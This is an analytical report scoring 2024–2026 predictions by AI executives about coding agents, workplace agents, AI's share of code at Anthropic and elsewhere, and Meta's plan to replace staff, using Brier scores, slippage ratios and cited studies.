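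It is fair to say that Garman was right about the direction of change, but nobody has shown that most developers had stopped typing code, even at Amazon. The evidence here would not refute a skeptic who had predicted in 2024 that most would still be writing some code by hand in June 2026.

The evidence on jobs is clearer. Lemire's *The data does not show mass unemployment* (2026) found that software developers made up a larger share of the US population in 2025 than in 2021, and that their average pay had risen slightly, to $148,000. His figures stop before Garman's deadline, but later reports do not describe a collapse either. In October, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that US software job listings had risen 15%, with senior and AI-related roles leading the recovery.

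Younger developers have fared much worse. Their employment fell 20%, according to the same article, and the Associated Press' *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (2026) described a difficult market for new graduates. Amazon has cut 30,000 jobs of all kinds, according to PPC Land, but it is also hiring 11,000 interns and junior employees, and Garman told Platformer that junior staff are as necessary as ever. Some job losses may not show up among a company's own staff. When Citigroup spends 30% less on outside vendors, programmers at those vendors may lose work.

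### Score entries

Cognition described Devin as a software engineer in the present tense, so the claim counts as a 90% prediction that was due immediately. Under a strict reading, Devin could do the whole job, including ambiguous projects. It still couldn't as late as November 2025, according to Cognition's own review, and Devin Bots are too new to show whether that has changed. Under a generous reading, the claim covers only ordinary tasks with clear instructions.

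A March 2024 claim implied a 90% probability that Devin could, on release, complete most ordinary, well-specified engineering tasks. It could not, so the claim's Brier score is 0.81. By Cognition's figures, Devin reached that standard by about November 2025, 20 months later. The claim has no slippage ratio because its deadline was immediate.

Mostaque's 2023 claim implied a 90% probability that there would be no programmers by 2028. The claim is unresolved, so it has no Brier score or slippage ratio. Judging by employment so far, programming jobs would have to collapse within two years for it to be true in the strict sense that nobody works as a programmer. The looser reading, that nobody types code for a living, is more plausible.

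In June 2024, Garman said it was possible that most developers would not be coding by June 2026, which counts here as a 50% probability. The claim is unproven if "not coding" means no longer typing code, and false if it means no longer working as developers. On the second reading, it had still not come true by December 2026, so the slippage ratio is at least 1.25. The Brier score is 0.25 whether or not the claim came true, because the forecast counts as 50%.

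## OpenAI's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known prediction about AI agents on January 6, 2025. He wrote in *Reflections* that OpenAI believed "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" during 2025 and materially change what companies produce. He hedged this more than his other claims that week. One sentence earlier he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", and VentureBeat quoted him telling Bloomberg that AGI would "probably" arrive during Donald Trump's term as president. About agents, he wrote only that we "may" see the "first" ones, gave no number of companies, and put "join the workforce" in quotation marks.

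Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, made a more specific prediction at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21. He said he thought 2025 was the year ChatGPT would go from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). His examples included filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, and he said, "We're going to be able to do that, no question."

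Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, was also at Davos. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO expects major AI breakthrough, plans to launch "virtual collaborators"* reported that he expected a major leap in AI assistants that year. He described a "virtual collaborator" that would write and test code, deploy it to a test system, talk to coworkers and write design documents. He was much less sure when AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything. "I don't know if it'll be 2027," he said in remarks quoted by Windows Central, though he did not expect it to take much longer.

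### From "may" to "the year of agents"

Axios' headline attributed the phrase "the year of AI agents" to Weil, but he did not call 2025 that in the interview. A day later, Axios' daily newsletter *AI+* (2025) wrote in its own voice that 2025 was "shaping up to be the year of the AI agent".

Some news outlets dropped Altman's "may" just as quickly. VentureBeat quoted his sentence correctly, but wrote in a subheading that agents "will join the workforce this year, Altman says". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* also opened with "will" and quoted the "may" further down. HR Grapevine's *OpenAI CEO* (2025) hedged with "could" in its headline, but called the agents "virtual employees".

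OpenAI's executives were partly responsible for this. At a conference in Las Vegas on March 11, Weil repeated his forecast without the "I think", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Product Chief Says ChatGPT Will Become Agentic in 2025*. He added that people would soon ask how many agents could work on their problems at once.

Some journalists were more cautious. Another Axios newsletter from Davos objected that the term "AI workers" would muddle the debate about the future of labor. Axios' *Fierce debate at Davos over AI's business value* (2025) contrasted Weil's optimism with the experience of companies that had run many AI pilots but struggled to find companywide value.

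*Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026), an article from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, said that Altman had expected "fully autonomous AIs" to enter the workforce in 2025, and counted this among the predictions that had failed. Altman had not mentioned full autonomy. OODA Loop relayed a report from Davos in January 2026 that made a similar prediction for the new year: "This will actually be the year of agentic AI."

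### Operator and ChatGPT agent

Altman's prediction is easier to judge in parts. For it to come true, companies had to release agents, the agents had to be reliable enough to trust with work, people had to use them widely, and the results had to change what companies produced.

OpenAI did the first of these on January 23, two days after Weil's interview, when it released a research preview of Operator, an agent that performed tasks in a web browser. Weil's forecast was much easier to make than it sounded, because he was describing a product that his company was about to launch. Axios was unimpressed by the demonstrations, which offered "slightly easier ways to buy concert tickets and order grocery deliveries".

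On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which combined Operator with Deep Research, its tool for compiling reports from the web. In *ChatGPT Agent*, Lee (2025) judged it a big improvement but "still not very useful" because it wasn't reliable enough for important tasks. Lee had liked Deep Research but criticized Operator, the part that acted on websites.

ChatGPT agent also lost most of its users. According to The Information, it peaked at four million paying weekly users around its launch, or about 11% of ChatGPT's 35 million paying weekly users. Within a few months it had fallen below one million, which would be less than 3% if the number of subscribers held steady. OpenAI had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. If that meant paying users, the agent met the goal only around its launch, and if it meant all 680 million weekly users, four million was only 0.6%. OpenAI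 also halved its forecast for 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

The two explanations for the decline have different implications for the prediction. A person with knowledge of the product told The Information that people didn't know what to do with a general-purpose agent that used a browser. A clearer product might fix that without any advance in AI. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* also mentioned problems with speed, reliability and security, which would have put off even someone with a clear use in mind. OpenAI responded by turning to specialized agents, such as one that researches products for shoppers.

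Other forecasters admitted that they had been too optimistic about consumer agents. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, had predicted that web agents would go mainstream in 2025 and marked that forecast "Wrong". In Search Engine Journal's *Scoring My 2025 Predictions*, the marketing adviser Kevin Indig counted his prediction of 100 million agent users as a miss. He had assumed that people would move from chatting with AI to delegating tasks to it once models reasoned better, and had underestimated how long they would take to trust software with their money. Weil's two examples required little trust, since a botched restaurant booking does little harm, but most people didn't hand even those chores to an agent.

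### Coding agents and company output

Agents did much better at programming. Coding agents work with files and commands instead of websites built for people, and they can run tests to find their own mistakes. Devin failed most of Answer.AI's tasks in January, but by November its customers were accepting most of the changes it proposed, according to Cognition.

Anthropic's sales also grew, with annualized revenue passing $9 billion by the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited by UWCISA (2026), a research center at the University of Waterloo. That figure covers everything Anthropic sells, so it is only indirect evidence of how much companies were paying for its coding agent, Claude Code.

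There is much less evidence that agents changed the output of companies in general. *2025 was the year of agentic AI. How did we do?* (Kell, 2025) reported a survey by the consulting firm Deloitte in which 30% of organizations were exploring agents and only 11% were using them in production. McKinsey found that 88% of the companies it studied used AI of some kind, but that number includes chatbots and older software.

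Some companies reported results from using agents. Capital One, a bank, built an agent that answers car buyers' questions and books test drives for dealerships. It said the agent was 55% more successful at turning leads into buyers. At PepsiCo, agents helped test software and found gaps that people working alone would have missed. The property company JLL had an agent that could adjust a building's temperature after a tenant complained. JLL's chief technology officer said developers were spending more of their time managing agents and less writing code.

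Salesforce, which sells agents for customer service and other work, had closed 18,000 deals for its Agentforce product since October 2024. The deals show that companies wanted to try agents, but they don't show whether the agents worked. Investors had hoped for faster adoption. The agent on Salesforce's own support site at first couldn't answer some questions and was too slow with some replies. After improvements, it had handled more than two million conversations.

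These examples come from the companies themselves, and most are of agents built for one job. They fit Altman's wording, which required only that the first agents change the output of some companies, but not the idea of a digital employee that a manager can assign to any project.

### Newport's case against the prediction

The best-known argument that the prediction failed is *Why Didn't AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport. He took Altman to mean that people would assign projects to agents as they do to human employees. Newport conceded that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become impressive at programming, and that it had seemed natural to expect the same skill to carry over to other work. But he argued that no equivalent products appeared for other kinds of work, and that ChatGPT agent fell "laughably short" of taking over major parts of people's jobs.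 In one case, it spent 14 minutes trying and failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a real estate website.

Newport then concluded more broadly that "we actually don't know how to build the digital employees" that OpenAI had promised. To support this, he quoted the skeptic Gary Marcus, who said the underlying technology could never deliver them, and the OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy, who preferred to speak of the "Decade of the Agent".

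One reader replied that Newport's points were mostly good, and that 2025 had turned out to be "just the year of coding agents". Another, a developer, wrote that almost everything about the job had changed within a few years, though reasoning loops still had to be debugged and did not always do anything useful. A third suggested that programming came first because it is much more structured than booking flights or negotiating over property, and because companies have more to gain from automating software development than from saving consumers a few minutes on a website.

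The reply about coding agents is good, because programmers are part of the workforce. Newport avoided it by treating Claude Code and Codex as achievements of "previous years", but Anthropic and OpenAI released them in 2025. If they count, the first agents did start work in the year Altman named, in a profession that produces much of what technology companies sell.

Newport was right about most other office work. But his evidence, a year of disappointing products, couldn't show that nobody knew how to build better ones. AutoGPT's failures in 2023 had looked just as discouraging for coding agents, which were handling well-specified tasks by the end of 2025.

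### Agents for office work in 2026

OpenAI tried again on July 9, 2026, with ChatGPT Work. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), the agent divides an assignment into steps and can work on it for hours, producing spreadsheets, slides and documents. It connects to services such as Slack and Google Drive, and can operate desktop software for its user. It was built for the jobs that ChatGPT agent had handled badly, but with a new model, GPT-5.6, and a clearer purpose.

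Less than two weeks later, ChatGPT Work and Codex together had 10 million weekly users. Most of them probably used Codex, which had about eight million in the middle of the month. More than a million people were using Codex for work outside software development. If ChatGPT Work accounted for the remaining two million or so users, about three million people were using OpenAI's agents for such work, fewer than the four million who had used ChatGPT agent at its peak.

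The number of users had not improved, so the better evidence of progress is how companies were using the agents. Virgin Atlantic, Nvidia, Zapier and RingCentral were early customers. Finance teams were using the agents to speed up month-end reporting and forecasting by having them pull data, reconcile figures and build presentations. This work is a recognizable part of an accountant's job and is more demanding than ordering groceries.

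Why people started using the new agents is less clear. Use of OpenAI's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after GPT-5.6 came out, which suggests that the better model attracted them. But Altman had also repeatedly reset usage limits to encourage people to try the agents. ChatGPT agent's use was also highest in the weeks around its launch, so figures from July can't show whether the new users stayed.

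Other companies were also moving agents into office work. At Davos in January, Bill McDermott, the chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, said he was using agents to automate his IT department and had moved its staff to other work. Google launched Gemini Spark, an always-on assistant that takes instructions by email, and by December OpenAI and Anthropic were selling always-on agents too. But in July The Next Web described agents as software that "needs watching". A manager who has to check every figure in an agent's report saves much less time than one who can trust it.

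### The research intern

OpenAI set a narrower goal in October 2025, during a livestream with Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. The Information attributed the prediction to Pachocki and stated it more firmly, as something OpenAI "expects". By the time the deadline arrived, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) reported that Altman had said OpenAI "would" have the intern.

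On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an intern, which it defined as a system that handles "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reproduced an OpenAI chart in which every category of automated research activity had grown since January.

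OpenAI also estimated that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of research for each workday by a human. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People still decide what needs doing, and several agents then work on separate parts of it. The ratio is also weak evidence of quality, since a lab could give agents a great deal of work and throw away much of what they produced.

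Gear Live objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. It also noted that the definition depends heavily on its qualifiers: the tasks are well defined, a person steers the work, and the work lasts days instead of months.

The first two qualifiers seem fair, since human interns also work under direction, usually on problems someone else chose. The third matters more, because an internship often lasts a whole summer, and an intern is expected to keep a project going when the first approach fails. OpenAI built an assistant that can do an intern's tasks, but neither the definition nor the 3.1 figure shows whether it can do a whole internship, which is harder.

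### Score entries

For Altman's January prediction, a generous reading requires agents to have changed the output of some companies, in any field. A strict reading requires companies to have delegated ordinary office projects to agents, with a visible effect on output well beyond software. The parts came out as follows:

| Part | Operator and ChatGPT agent, end of 2025 | Coding agents, end of 2025 | Agents for other office work, late 2026 |
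|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliable | No | Yes, on well-specified tasks | On some tasks, with supervision |
| Widely used | Only briefly | Probably, judging by sales | By a few million people in July |
| Changed company output | No sign of it | Yes, at some companies | At some companies, by an unknown amount |

In January 2025, Altman said that agents "may" join the workforce and change companies' output by the end of the year, which implied a 50% probability. The claim was true on the generous reading, with a slippage ratio of no more than 1, and false on the strict one. Finance teams were delegating projects to agents by July 2026, 18 months after the post, so the workforce half of the strict claim has a ratio of 1.5. A broad effect on output was still unproven in December 2026, so the ratio for the whole strict claim is at least 1.9. The Brier score is 0.25 on both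 readings. VentureBeat and NDTV replaced "may" with "will", which would have scored 0.01 on the generous reading and 0.81 on the strict one.

Weil's January 2025 claim implied a 90% probability that ChatGPT would be able to do online chores by the end of the year. If "able" means that ChatGPT could sometimes do them, the claim was true and its Brier score is 0.01. The slippage ratio is then close to zero, because Operator was released two days after the claim. If users had to be able to rely on the result, the claim was false and its Brier score is 0.81. ChatGPT had still not been shown to do such chores dependably in December 2026, so the slippage ratio is at least 2.

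Amodei's January 2025 claim implied a 70% probability that a virtual collaborator would arrive that year. On a generous reading, the claim was true because Claude Code could write and test code by then, which gives a Brier score of 0.09 and a ratio of no more than 1. On a strict reading, the collaborator also had to deal with coworkers and work independently across a whole job. No product did that in 2025, so the Brier score is 0.49. If Anthropic's always-on agent, Duet, meets that standard, the ratio is no more than 2.

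In October 2025, Altman called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, which implied a 50% probability. The prediction came true by OpenAI's definition, with a slippage ratio of about 1 and a Brier score of 0.25. It is unproven under a stricter definition, in which the assistant must carry a project for months as a human intern would. The goal of a full AI researcher by March 2028 is still open.

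## Anthropic's prediction that AI would write 90% of code

In January 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast a "virtual collaborator" in terms vague enough to be true on one reading and false on another. In March he was more specific about part of the same idea, predicting at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months.

### What Amodei said

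In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, the moderator asked how AI would affect jobs. Amodei said AI was making the most progress in programming. He described a world in which AI writes 90% of the code and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it.

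Amodei immediately added that a programmer would still have to specify what the app should do, make the main design decisions, fit the code together with other people's and judge whether the design was secure. He expected AI to make people more productive as long as they kept these parts of the job, but he thought it would eventually take over "all those little islands" too.

Amodei was therefore making two forecasts with different levels of confidence. "I think we'll be there" is weaker than a plain "will", so this report treats it as "probably", or 70%. That is close to the only probability he gave that evening, when he said he was "70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI would be able to do any remote work that people do. He used "may" for the forecast about essentially all code, which this report treats as 50%.

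Some coverage dropped Amodei's hedge, as had happened with Altman's "may" two months earlier. Fortune's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) quoted the "may" correctly, but a photo caption in the article said AI would be writing all code by the following March. The article also changed "the code" to "all the code produced", which settled a question Amodei had left open.

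### Whose code, and which code

Amodei never said whose code he meant. His phrase "what we are finding" suggests code written at Anthropic, but "a world where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" suggests code across the whole industry, which is probably how most listeners understood him. Both readings are reasonable, but the prediction's accuracy differs greatly between them.

The forecast was bold even for Anthropic alone. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, says the company's model Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of its merged code (code accepted into a team's shared codebase) before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Amodei was predicting that this share would reach 90% within half a year.

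The result also depends on which code counts. Suppose that in one week a team merges 1,000 lines, half of them written by Claude, and Claude also writes 4,000 lines of throwaway scripts. Claude has then written 50% of the merged code but 90% of all the code. Both figures are correct, but most people who ask how much code an engineer has written mean merged code.

### Greenblatt's audit

In October 2025, a little over seven months after the prediction, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research assessed whether it had come true. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* considers only Anthropic's own code, the more charitable reading of the prediction's scope. Greenblatt estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines Anthropic merged, though a minority of teams had reached 90%. He thought the company's share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if everything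 useful counted, including scripts that ran only once.

Greenblatt had no access to Anthropic's data, so the 50% is an informed guess based on public statements and private conversations with employees. It fits well with the figures Anthropic published later, which show the share still climbing in 2026.

Amodei's account was more optimistic. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. The next month, he told Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". News articles reported his first answer but left out this qualification.

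Amodei's claims do not show that his prediction came true. A share of 70% would have missed the target by 20 points, and a claim about many teams does not establish the share for the whole company. He had a better case when he complained that people thought the forecast had failed because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. He had said in March that programmers would still be needed. But Greenblatt's objection was about the code, so Amodei's complaint did not answer it.

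Greenblatt was less troubled by the bold forecast than by Amodei's reluctance to admit that it had been wrong. He pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast, and asked Anthropic to publish the share of code written by AI in an official document, with an exact definition. He also praised Amodei for making a checkable prediction, and worried that criticism like his would discourage others from making them.

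The audit also estimated how far off the prediction was. Amodei's range of three to six months suggests a best guess of about four and a half months, from which Greenblatt inferred a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six. He expected it to actually take nine to 15 months. Greenblatt had doubted the prediction, and he estimated that his own forecast would have scored better than Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit".

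The logarithmic score compares forecasters by the probability each gave to what happened, and its unit is the bit. A lead of one bit means that one forecaster gave the outcome twice as much probability as the other. Amodei's 65% left 35% for AI missing the deadline. A doubter who gave the prediction a 10% chance left 90%, and so leads by log₂(0.90 / 0.35), or about 1.4 bits. Greenblatt's slightly smaller figure fits a doubter who gave it 20% to 25%.

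A lead of 1.4 bits is modest. Someone who started with no preference between Amodei's odds and the doubter's should now lean towards the doubter's by 72% to 28%. It would take several more misses like this one to show that Amodei was badly calibrated.

### When Anthropic passed 90%

In January 2026, ten months after the prediction, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that AI was writing between 70% and 90% of the company's code. This was the first company-wide figure after Greenblatt's audit. Individual engineers and products were ahead of the company as a whole. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said AI wrote all of his code, and Claude Code had written about 90% of its own.

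In June, Anthropic did roughly what Greenblatt had asked, reporting that Claude had written more than 80% of the lines of code merged in May 2026. Anthropic explained in a footnote that its leaders' figure of "90% or more" included scripts and experimental code. This confirmed Greenblatt's explanation for the gap between his estimate and Amodei's.

Anthropic called the 80% figure conservative because its system for tracing who wrote each line missed some of Claude's work, and because the remaining lines included code that other software had generated automatically. Anthropic did not say how much code was generated this way, but the amount could matter a good deal. If, for example, Claude wrote 82% of the lines and automatic tools wrote another 9%, Claude would already have written 90% of the code that a person might otherwise have typed.

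September 2026 is the earliest month for which a formal document puts the share above 90%. Anthropic filed that document, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26 in preparation for selling shares to the public. According to Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the filing credits Claude with over 90% of the company's code contributions that month. It does not define a "contribution" or state how much of the code went into use without human changes. It also warns that outsiders have not verified several of the company's metrics.

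| Date | Months after the prediction | Claude's share | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | – | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic's records |
| September 2025 | 6 | 70% to 90% | "Code written at Anthropic" | Amodei's remarks |
| October 2025 | 7 | About 50% | Merged code | Redwood Research's estimate |
| January 2026 | 10 | 70% to 90% | Not specified | Spokesperson |
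| May 2026 | 14 | Over 80% | Merged code | Anthropic's records |
| September 2026 | 18 | Over 90% | "Contributions", not defined | Securities filing |

If "contributions" means roughly the same as merged code, Anthropic took at most 18 months to reach 90%. It may have taken several months less, since the filing covers only one month and the May figure was conservative. Greenblatt's range of nine to 15 months (December 2025 to June 2026) is possible but unconfirmed. If the filing also counts scripts, AI's share of merged code might have passed 90% later than September, or not at all.

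The twelve-month forecast did worse. "Essentially all" has to mean more than 90%, because Amodei presented it as the next step. The figures from January and May 2026 suggest that Anthropic was well short of that in March. The September figure of "over 90%" might be 91% or 99%, so the filing does not show whether the company has since reached "essentially all".

### The rest of the industry

Outside the AI companies, the share of code written by AI was far lower. When the six months were up, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that the forecast was nowhere near coming true. It cited Google, where AI was generating more than 25% of new code in late 2024, and Microsoft, whose chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said "maybe 20%, 30%" in April 2025. These figures were at least five months old by September, so they understate the companies'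 shares at that point. Even so, each company would have had to triple its reported share to reach 90%.

A study in the journal Science, which Fortune described in January 2026, measured code directly instead of relying on executives' claims. It found that AI had written about 29% of the Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) that US programmers posted on GitHub, and a smaller share in other countries. The study covers only public code in one language, but it is the best of the early estimates because no company was reporting on itself.

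The Information asked Claude to grade Anthropic's prediction. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI generated about 40% of all code but only 20% to 25% of the code that went into use. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, though it agrees with the other evidence. The head of Julius AI, a startup, told The Information that he would not be surprised if AI was writing or drafting 90% of front-end code, which controls what users see. He thought the share was much lower for back-end code.

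In the same week as Amodei's prediction, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told an audience at the SXSW festival that AI could write 20% to 30% of code, "not 90%". He argued that there were as many cases where automated programming did not make sense as cases where it did. Krishna gave no deadline, so his prediction can't be scored. His figure was much closer than Amodei's to the share of code AI wrote across the industry in 2025, but it was far too low as a limit on what AI could do, since AI was writing a larger share of Anthropic's code within months.

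The industry has changed since these estimates were made. GitHub recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes to code) in 2025. By mid-2026, Anthropic noted, GitHub was recording 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. If people were still making one billion of those, AI and other software would account for 93%. But commits vary greatly in size, automated tools were making some of them before agents existed, and many belong to hobby projects that nobody uses. It is plausible that AI now writes most of the world's new code, but the commit counts do not establish that it writes 90% of the code that companies merge.

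### Why code share is not productivity

Greenblatt guessed that engineers at Anthropic would get less than twice as much done if AI wrote 90% of their code, far short of the tenfold gain that figure might suggest. AI makes code so easy to produce that people ask for a lot of code they would never have bothered to write, such as a web page for viewing the results of a single experiment. This extra code raises AI's share much faster than it raises the value of the work.

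One reader of the audit found a gain of less than twofold hard to believe and would have been surprised by anything under fourfold. The reader argued that if the 90% referred to merged code, and engineers were still responsible for its quality, then Anthropic must have lowered its standards a great deal for the gain to be so small.

The objection has some merit, but writing code is only part of a developer's job. Developers at AWS reported coding for only about an hour a day. If an AI did 90% of that coding without supervision, it would save each of them 54 minutes, or 11% of an eight-hour day. Agents could save more time by also taking over testing and debugging, but less if people have to check their work. At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

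METR, the organization that measures time horizons, tested how AI affected developers' speed in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which typically took about two hours. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, with Claude models from that period.

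The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Because there were so few developers, the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%.

The random assignment makes this strong evidence about those developers, but they were not typical. They knew their projects so well that they had little to learn from an assistant, and the projects had high standards for new code. A newcomer to a codebase might have gained a lot from the same tools. The study also gives a more general reason to doubt self-reports, since the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped. ITPro described a similar result from a less rigorous study by Fastly, a cloud company, which found that the time developers spent fixing AI's code roughly cancelled out the time it saved.

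METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. This time, developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

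Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the others. AI then cuts the total from ten hours to seven and a half. If the developer holds back the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial will find no benefit. The random assignment is still valid for the remaining tasks, but they don't represent the developer's work as a whole. METR decided to change the design of its experiments because of this problem.

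Anthropic's own evidence suggests larger gains, but it is less reliable. In March 2026 the company polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with its newest model as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. It also gave examples of work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as more than 800 fixes Claude made in April 2026, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years.

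Counting lines of code gives even more dramatic results. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Montoro reported that the securities filing put the average for the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing. If they do, engineers' output of code rose more than fivefold from one quarter to the next, and their useful work is very unlikely to have grown that much.

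### Score entries

Each deadline has one entry for Anthropic's code and one for everyone's. "Code" means merged code, since most people would understand the claim that way.

Amodei's March 2025 claim implied a 70% probability that AI would be writing 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2025. The claim had not come true by its deadline, so its Brier score is 0.49. If the securities filing counts merged code, AI reached 90% by September 2026, at most 18 months after the claim, and the slippage ratio is between 1.2 and 3. If scripts that run only once also count, the claim may have been true or nearly true by the deadline, but nobody has published a measurement that would show this.

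The same claim implied a 70% probability that AI would be writing 90% of all companies' code by September 2025. That prediction was false, so its Brier score is 0.49. AI had still not been shown to write that share of code in December 2026, so the slippage ratio is at least 3.5.

Amodei's second claim implied a 50% probability that AI would be writing essentially all of Anthropic's code by March 2026. This did not happen, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.25. By December 2026, Anthropic still had not shown that AI was writing essentially all of its code, so the slippage ratio is at least 1.75.

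The second claim also implied a 50% probability that AI would be writing essentially all code everywhere by March 2026. That did not happen. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.25 and a slippage ratio of at least 1.75.

The scores for the six-month claim depend on how much confidence Amodei's "I think" expressed. They would be 0.42 with Greenblatt's 65%, and 0.81 if Amodei meant a plain "will".

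## Meta, Klarna and Salesforce: plans to replace staff with agents

Unlike Amodei, who could only forecast how much code AI would write at other companies, the heads of Meta, Klarna and Salesforce could act on their forecasts by hiring fewer people or laying some off. This makes their predictions harder to judge, because a chief executive can cut jobs whether or not an agent can do the work. An agent may also do a task well without replacing anyone, and service may get worse after a company cuts jobs. Each case therefore needs separate verdicts on whether the agent could do the task, whether the company cut staff, and whether the cuts lasted without a loss of quality.

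### Zuckerberg's mid-level engineer

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" (Fortune, 2025). He was more careful with investors later that month, saying he expected 2025 to be the year when it "becomes possible to build" an agent with the abilities of a good mid-level engineer (Fortune, 2025). A prototype would fulfil that prediction, whereas he had told Rogan that companies would probably have such an AI that year.

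Zuckerberg made another forecast that April, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code "going toward these efforts", meaning the coding and research agents that Meta was building to improve its Llama models. The interview's title, *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, extended the forecast to the whole company, as did Engadget's headline, *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code*, though Engadget's article explained which projects he meant. The article also embedded a post on X claiming that AI would write better code than "top engineers", whereas Zuckerberg had compared it with "the average very good person on the team".

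In the same interview, Zuckerberg gave a good reason not to expect too much from faster coding. When Meta tried to automate experiments on how it ranks advertisements, it found that its employees already had more good ideas than they could test, because each test needed computing power and hundreds of thousands or millions of users. An AI that produced more ideas would not help until its ideas were better than those already waiting to be tested.

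A year later Meta reported moderate gains. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Susan Li, said output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents. Among the heaviest users of AI coding tools, output had risen 80% in a year. Li did not define "output", and the heaviest users may have been improving faster than their colleagues anyway. Meta ended 2025 with over 78,800 employees, 6% more than a year earlier.

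Zuckerberg went further on the same call, saying that "a single, very talented person" was starting to accomplish projects that used to require big teams (Axios, *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce*, 2026).

### Project OT

By then Zuckerberg and his senior executives had met at his compound in Hawaii and drawn up a plan based on that idea, called Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Katie Paul revealed it in a Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026). Under the plan, AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller, "talent-dense" groups of people would oversee it. Executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, with one round of changes in May 2026 and another in November.

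A human-resources executive projected that the layoffs would at least match Meta's cuts of about 25% three years earlier. In *The Pulse* (2026), Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, suspected a total of 30% to 40%. Meta confirmed the 60% figure but said it applied only to scenarios for certain teams. According to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, the company added that these scenarios always included moving people to other jobs instead of laying them off.

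The executives admired startups in Asia that were organized around AI. Under an internal "AI-Native Playbook", pods of three to five people replaced product teams of 10 to 20 specialists, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026). Engineers, designers and product managers would all have the title "builder", and one unit head would oversee 30 to 50 of them without middle managers. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

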